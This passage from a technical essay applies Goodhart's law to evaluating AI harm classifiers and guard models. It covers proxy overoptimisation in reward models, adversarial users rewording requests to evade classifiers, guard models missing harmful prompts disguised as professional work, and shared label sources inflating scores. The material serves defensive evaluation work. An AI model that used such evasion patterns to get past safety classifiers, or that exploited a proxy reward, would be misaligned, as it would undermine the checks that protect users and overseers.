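The extremal variant occurs when optimisation goes beyond the range in which the proxy and the target were related. Among crude classifiers, those that agree more closely with "dangerous topic" labels probably catch more harm, because a classifier has to recognise talk of explosives to catch instructions for a bomb. But once a classifier flags all the harmful exchanges on the topic, it can agree with the labels more closely only by flagging more homework questions.

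Causal failures happen when someone changes the proxy without changing the target. For example, an operator might measure precision as the share of flags that reviewers confirm, then start showing reviewers the classifier's score. If high scores make reviewers more likely to confirm flags, measured precision will rise even though the classifier flags the same exchanges as before.

The adversarial variant involves other people with their own goals. An attacker who knows what the classifier looks for can disguise a request. Incentives can also cause problems, as in the story of colonial officials in India who paid for dead cobras, which led people to breed cobras for the money. Similarly, a company that paid red-teamers for each successful attack might receive 50 rewordings of one attack and mistake them for 50 separate weaknesses in its classifier.

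*Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”* objects that "adversarial" is too broad a category and that the regressional variant doesn't seem to be what Goodhart's original law was about. The second objection is fair, since in the regressional case the proxy still points in the right direction. *Embedded Agency* (2019) calls regressional Goodhart the easiest form to overcome, because Bayes' rule gives how much to discount the proxy, whereas the extremal form involves a sharp change in behaviour that is harder to anticipate.

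### How much of a gain carries over

The discount comes from a simple model in which the proxy score equals the target plus an independent error. If both follow normal distributions:

expected gain in target = gain in proxy × Var(target) / (Var(target) + Var(error))

Suppose a team's classifiers differ in true recall with a standard deviation of 4 percentage points. A test on 50 positives adds sampling error with a standard deviation of about 5.7 points. The variances are 16 and 32, so on average a third of a classifier's measured lead is real. A classifier that scores 12 points above average is probably about 4 points better than average. With 500 positives, the error variance falls to 3.2 and the real share of the lead rises to five sixths. In the example of 20 equal classifiers, true recall doesn't vary, so none of the lead is real.

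Labelling more exchanges won't reduce the errors in the judge's labels. If the judge's biases favour some classifiers over others with a standard deviation of 4 points, at most half of a classifier's lead on those labels carries over to the true labels, however many exchanges the judge labels.

By this formula, a higher proxy score always predicts a better classifier. Whether that holds in practice depends on how often very large errors occur. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) shows that when errors are normally distributed, the proxy loses its value extremely slowly as selection becomes stricter. With other error distributions, the gains from stricter selection can stop or reverse.

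Raising the proxy score can stop improving expected recall. Suppose, for example, that true recall is equally likely to take any value from 0 to 1, and that the proxy score is true recall plus an exponentially distributed error that averages 0.1. Over most of the range, expected recall is about 0.1 below the proxy score. Once the score passes 1, expected recall stays at 0.90, and any further increase in the score is error.

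If very large errors are more common still, as in a power-law distribution, expected recall peaks and then falls back towards the average of 0.5. The highest scores then come from very large errors that could happen to a classifier of any quality. Accidentally training on the test set would be such an error, because it can give a poor classifier a perfect score.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang suggest a cautious rule for errors with such heavy tails. By their rule, choosing the best 5% of candidates, such as one classifier out of 20, is safe only if the proxy's correlation with the target is nearly 0.999. The rule is far too strict when errors are normally distributed, but evaluators seldom know how common extreme errors are. The results also mostly assume that the error is independent of the target. This is doubtful for harm labels, because a judge may make most of its mistakes on subtle harm. *The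 Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) formalises Goodhart's law without that assumption.

### The overoptimisation experiments

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022), a paper from OpenAI, reported an early measurement of the rise and fall. It studied reward models, which predict which of two replies a person would prefer. Developers use these predictions as a proxy for human judgement when training chatbots.

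Collecting enough human judgements would have cost too much, so the researchers used one large "gold" reward model in place of human labellers. It labelled 100,000 pairs of replies. They trained smaller proxy models on most of those labels, then optimised a language model for the proxy's score using either reinforcement learning or best-of-n sampling, which generates n replies and keeps the one the proxy scores highest.

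The gold score rose at first and later fell, while the proxy score kept rising. For best-of-n sampling, a short formula fitted the gold score:

gold score = d × (a − b × d)

Here d measures how far the optimised model's replies have moved from the original model's. It is the square root of the KL divergence, a standard statistical distance. The constants a and b depend on the proxy. The gold score peaks at d = a/(2b) and, by the formula, returns to its starting value at twice that distance. Gao and colleagues chose this formula using values of n up to 1,000, then tested it successfully with n up to 60,000.

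Larger proxy models and more training labels both reduced the decline. With fewer than about 2,000 labelled pairs, the proxies were barely better than chance. A penalty for moving too far from the original model worked no better than stopping early. Gao and colleagues attribute the decline mainly to extremal Goodhart, because the regressional formula predicts that the gold score never falls.

These experiments optimised a text generator, so the numbers don't transfer directly to harm classifiers. The gold model also stood in for people, so the results leave out any gap between its labels and what people wanted. When the target is harm, that gap may be larger than the one between the proxy and the gold model.

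### When people adapt to the classifier

Suppose the 100 harmful exchanges in the running example come from 100 people deliberately seeking harmful help, and the classifier blocks 90 of them. Half of those 90 give up. The other 45 reword their requests, and the classifier catches only 40% of the new versions. The ten who got through the first time repeat what worked.

The classifier now catches 18 of 55 harmful attempts, so its recall has fallen to 33%. It still catches 90% of those in the original test set, but that score is accurate only for the earlier traffic. Labels from live traffic may not reveal the change either, since reviewers mostly see what the classifier flags.

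Recall also understates how useful the classifier is here. It reduces the number of people who get what they want from 100 to 37, but any measure based on remaining attempts leaves out the benefit of the 45 who gave up.

Adaptation to the classifier matters most for harms that people seek on purpose. A user whose delusion the chatbot confirms isn't trying to evade the classifier. If past positives for that kind of harm go out of date, the more likely cause is that a new version of the chatbot writes differently.

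### Guard models on new prompts

Companies publish guard models, classifiers that other developers can use to screen prompts and replies. Young (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, tested ten of them on 1,300 prompts from public datasets and 145 new prompts written for the study. All nine models in the published comparison were less accurate on the new prompts.

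Accuracy is a poor guide here because the two sets contain different mixtures. About 500 of the 1,300 public prompts were harmless, compared with only 10 of the 145 new ones. A model that rarely flags anything would therefore lose accuracy on the new set even if its recall stayed the same. The study's other figures make it possible to work out approximate recall (the ranges allow for not knowing how each model did on the ten harmless new prompts):

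| Guard model | Accuracy, public | Accuracy, new | Recall, public | Recall, new |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 91.0% | 33.8% | about 90% | 29–36% |
| WildGuard-7B | 87.1% | 41.5% | about 84% | 37–44% |
| Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B | 56.2% | 49.7% | about 50% | 46–53% |
| LlamaGuard-3-8B | 51.1% | 24.8% | about 22% | 19–27% |

Qwen3Guard and WildGuard caught a much smaller share of the new harmful prompts. LlamaGuard's accuracy fell by 26 points, but its recall hardly changed, so the different mixture of prompts explains nearly all of the drop.

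The study doesn't establish why recall fell for the first two models. They may have been trained on the public prompts or very similar ones, though Young acknowledges that the gap doesn't prove this. The new prompts were also harder, because many disguised a harmful purpose as professional work. Testing the models on new prompts as blunt as the public ones would help separate the two explanations.

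Young recommends judging guard models primarily by how well they generalise, and singles out Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B for having the smallest gap between its scores on old and new prompts. But that model caught only about half of the harmful prompts in either set and wrongly flagged a third of the harmless ones, so a small gap is a poor goal in itself. An operator should care about recall on new prompts at a tolerable false positive rate, whatever the score on old prompts.

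### Training and test labels from the same source

Public benchmarks can mislead even when no test prompt appears in the training data. Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, collected 105,000 prompts from 18 datasets and trained probes to tell malicious prompts from harmless ones. In the usual kind of test, the probe sees some prompts from every dataset in training and others in testing. Fomin compared this with holding out one whole dataset at a time:

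| Model the probe reads | AUROC, usual test | AUROC, dataset held out |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.996 | 0.912 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.999 | 0.920 |
| Qwen-3.5-4B | 0.998 | 0.845 |
| Qwen-3.5-2B | 0.998 | 0.829 |

For Llama, the share of harmful-harmless pairs in the wrong order rose from 0.4% to 8.8%, a factor of 22.

One likely reason is that a prompt's dataset can reveal its label. Six of the datasets contained only malicious prompts and five only harmless ones, so a probe could do well by learning that anything resembling an office email is harmless. A separate classifier could identify a prompt's dataset 96.6% of the time. But single-class datasets can't be the whole explanation, because the gap in accuracy was 12.5 points on five datasets with a better mixture of malicious and harmless prompts. Removing 14 features that looked like shortcuts changed the AUROC by only 0.1 points,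 and Fomin doesn't claim that shortcuts cause the gap.

Some of the drop in AUROC may come from how it was calculated. Each held-out dataset has its own probe, and Fomin pools the scores from all the probes before computing AUROC. If one probe generally gives higher scores than another, the pooled AUROC falls even if each probe ranks its own dataset well. The study also covers prompts rather than replies, and Fomin works for a security vendor. The accuracy figures for single datasets still show that the problem is real, though its size varies. Accuracy fell from 94.5% to 69.1% on one dataset, but only from 97.9% to 96.7% on another.

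Training and evaluation labels can share a source in the same way. Suppose a judge finds 90 of the 100 harmful exchanges in the running example and wrongly labels 110 harmless ones as harmful. A classifier trained on the judge's labels flags 190 of those 200 exchanges and no others, and 86 of the 190 are truly harmful. The classifier has 95% recall and 100% precision when measured against the judge's labels, but 86% recall and 45% precision when measured against expert labels.

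Cunningham and colleagues trained the probe in Anthropic's 2026 system on soft labels, which are probabilities of harm, produced by a version of Claude Sonnet 4 that they had fine-tuned as a classifier. The probe could therefore copy that classifier's mistakes. The researchers report similar performance with hard labels, the yes-or-no labels from their synthetic data pipeline.

This is mildly reassuring, because the hard labels should have worked better if the teacher had added many mistakes. But the teacher was presumably trained on the same synthetic data, so both sets of labels may share errors that wouldn't show up in the comparison. The test was more independent than the training, because people wrote the attacks and a rubric grader, rather than the teacher, judged the replies. But the grader was also a language model, so it may have shared some of the teacher's criteria for what counts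 as harmful.

### What the remedies cost

Holding out expert-labelled cases until the end guards against luck and errors in the proxy. Constructed positives may need little more than one expert label each. Natural positives need far more, because only one in twelve flagged exchanges is harmful. Finding 50 would take about 600 labels, or 50 hours of expert time, and all 50 would be harm that the current classifier already catches.

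Even then, a recall of 80% measured on 50 positives has a margin of error of about 11 percentage points. A test of that size would detect a collapse like Qwen3Guard's but would probably miss a five-point drop.

Using one judge for training and another for testing needs few expert labels. It works best if the judges make different mistakes, as the purpose-built and general judges did in Gao's comparison. Changing the judge will change every classifier's score, so the evaluator should compare how much each score rose with tuning, not the scores themselves. If tuning raised a classifier's score by ten points with the training judge and two points with the other, most of the gain probably came from fitting the first judge's errors. Language models also share some mistakes, so a gain that appears with both judges may still not be real.

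Holding out whole sources of data, as Fomin did, needs no new labels, but developers have to train a separate classifier for each source they leave out. This takes little computing time for a probe but could take too much for a large fine-tuned model. Fomin cautions that the method doesn't test resistance to attackers who adapt.

Rotating the test set helps limit both adaptation to the test cases and their exposure. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) argues that what we can learn from a benchmark score depends on the benchmark's age and exposure, and that the useful information eventually comes mostly from the few items that are still hard and unexposed. *Research Methodologies for Cybersecurity in Enterprise Environments* (2026) recommends using tasks made after a model's training cutoff and treating public benchmark scores as an upper bound. A public score isn't always an upper bound, though,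 because wrong labels in the benchmark can make a good classifier look bad.

Some evidence suggests that new items help. *Fine-Grained Benchmark Generation for Comprehensive Evaluation of Foundation Models* (2026) tested whether three recent models could guess answer options from multiple-choice questions, which is easier for a model that has seen the questions before. The models succeeded much less often on newly generated questions than on three existing benchmarks. However, the questions came from different sources, so the older ones may have been easier to guess.

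Replacing 50 natural positives every month would require about 600 more labels each time. Scores from different months would also be hard to compare unless some cases stayed the same, as half of the questions did in Anthropic's bounty programme.

Limiting how often developers consult a test set requires no extra labels, but it gives them less guidance. The limit matters most when each result shapes the next version. Suppose a team tries 20 small changes that have no effect on true recall, each equally likely to gain or lose one of the 50 test positives. About ten will seem to raise recall by two points each. If each of those ten gains a different positive, combining them raises measured recall by 20 points, whereas choosing the best of 20 finished classifiers inflated it by only ten. An evaluator can reduce this inflation by telling developers only whether a version passed, because that gives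 them much less information to tune to than a score for each case.

Cunningham and colleagues warn that relying only on synthetic benchmarks can lead to overfitting, and recommend adding regular human red-teaming. Red-teaming takes fewer labels than finding natural positives, but it requires skilled attackers.

### Why optimise a proxy at all

A team with no expert labels still has to choose a classifier. If it ignores the proxy, it will choose based on its impressions of a few examples. Those impressions are also a proxy, and nobody has measured their errors.

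Even a poor proxy can be well worth using. If we choose the classifier with the highest recall on 50 positives from 20 whose true recalls have a standard deviation of 4 points, only a third of its measured lead is real, on average. Its true recall is still, on average, 4.3 points above that of a classifier chosen at random. Perfect measurement would raise this gain to 7.5 points, so choosing with the noisy test achieves more than half of the possible improvement. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the gold score also improved before it declined.

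Anthropic, for example, trained its classifiers largely on generated labels, and human red-teamers still found them hard to break. If Anthropic had waited for enough natural examples of people getting help with weapons, it would not have deployed a classifier until the harm had happened many times.

The argument fails if the proxy favours classifiers that are worse than average, as topic labels did when they ranked the topic detector above the perfect harm detector. It also doesn't justify reporting the proxy score as recall. An operator who believes recall is 90% when it is 80% will expect 10 missed harms per million exchanges instead of 20, and may drop another safeguard as a result. A team can limit both risks by testing occasional versions of the classifier on the same 50 expert-confirmed positives and stopping when the proxy score keeps rising but the number caught does not. With so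 few cases, the team would notice only a fairly large decline.
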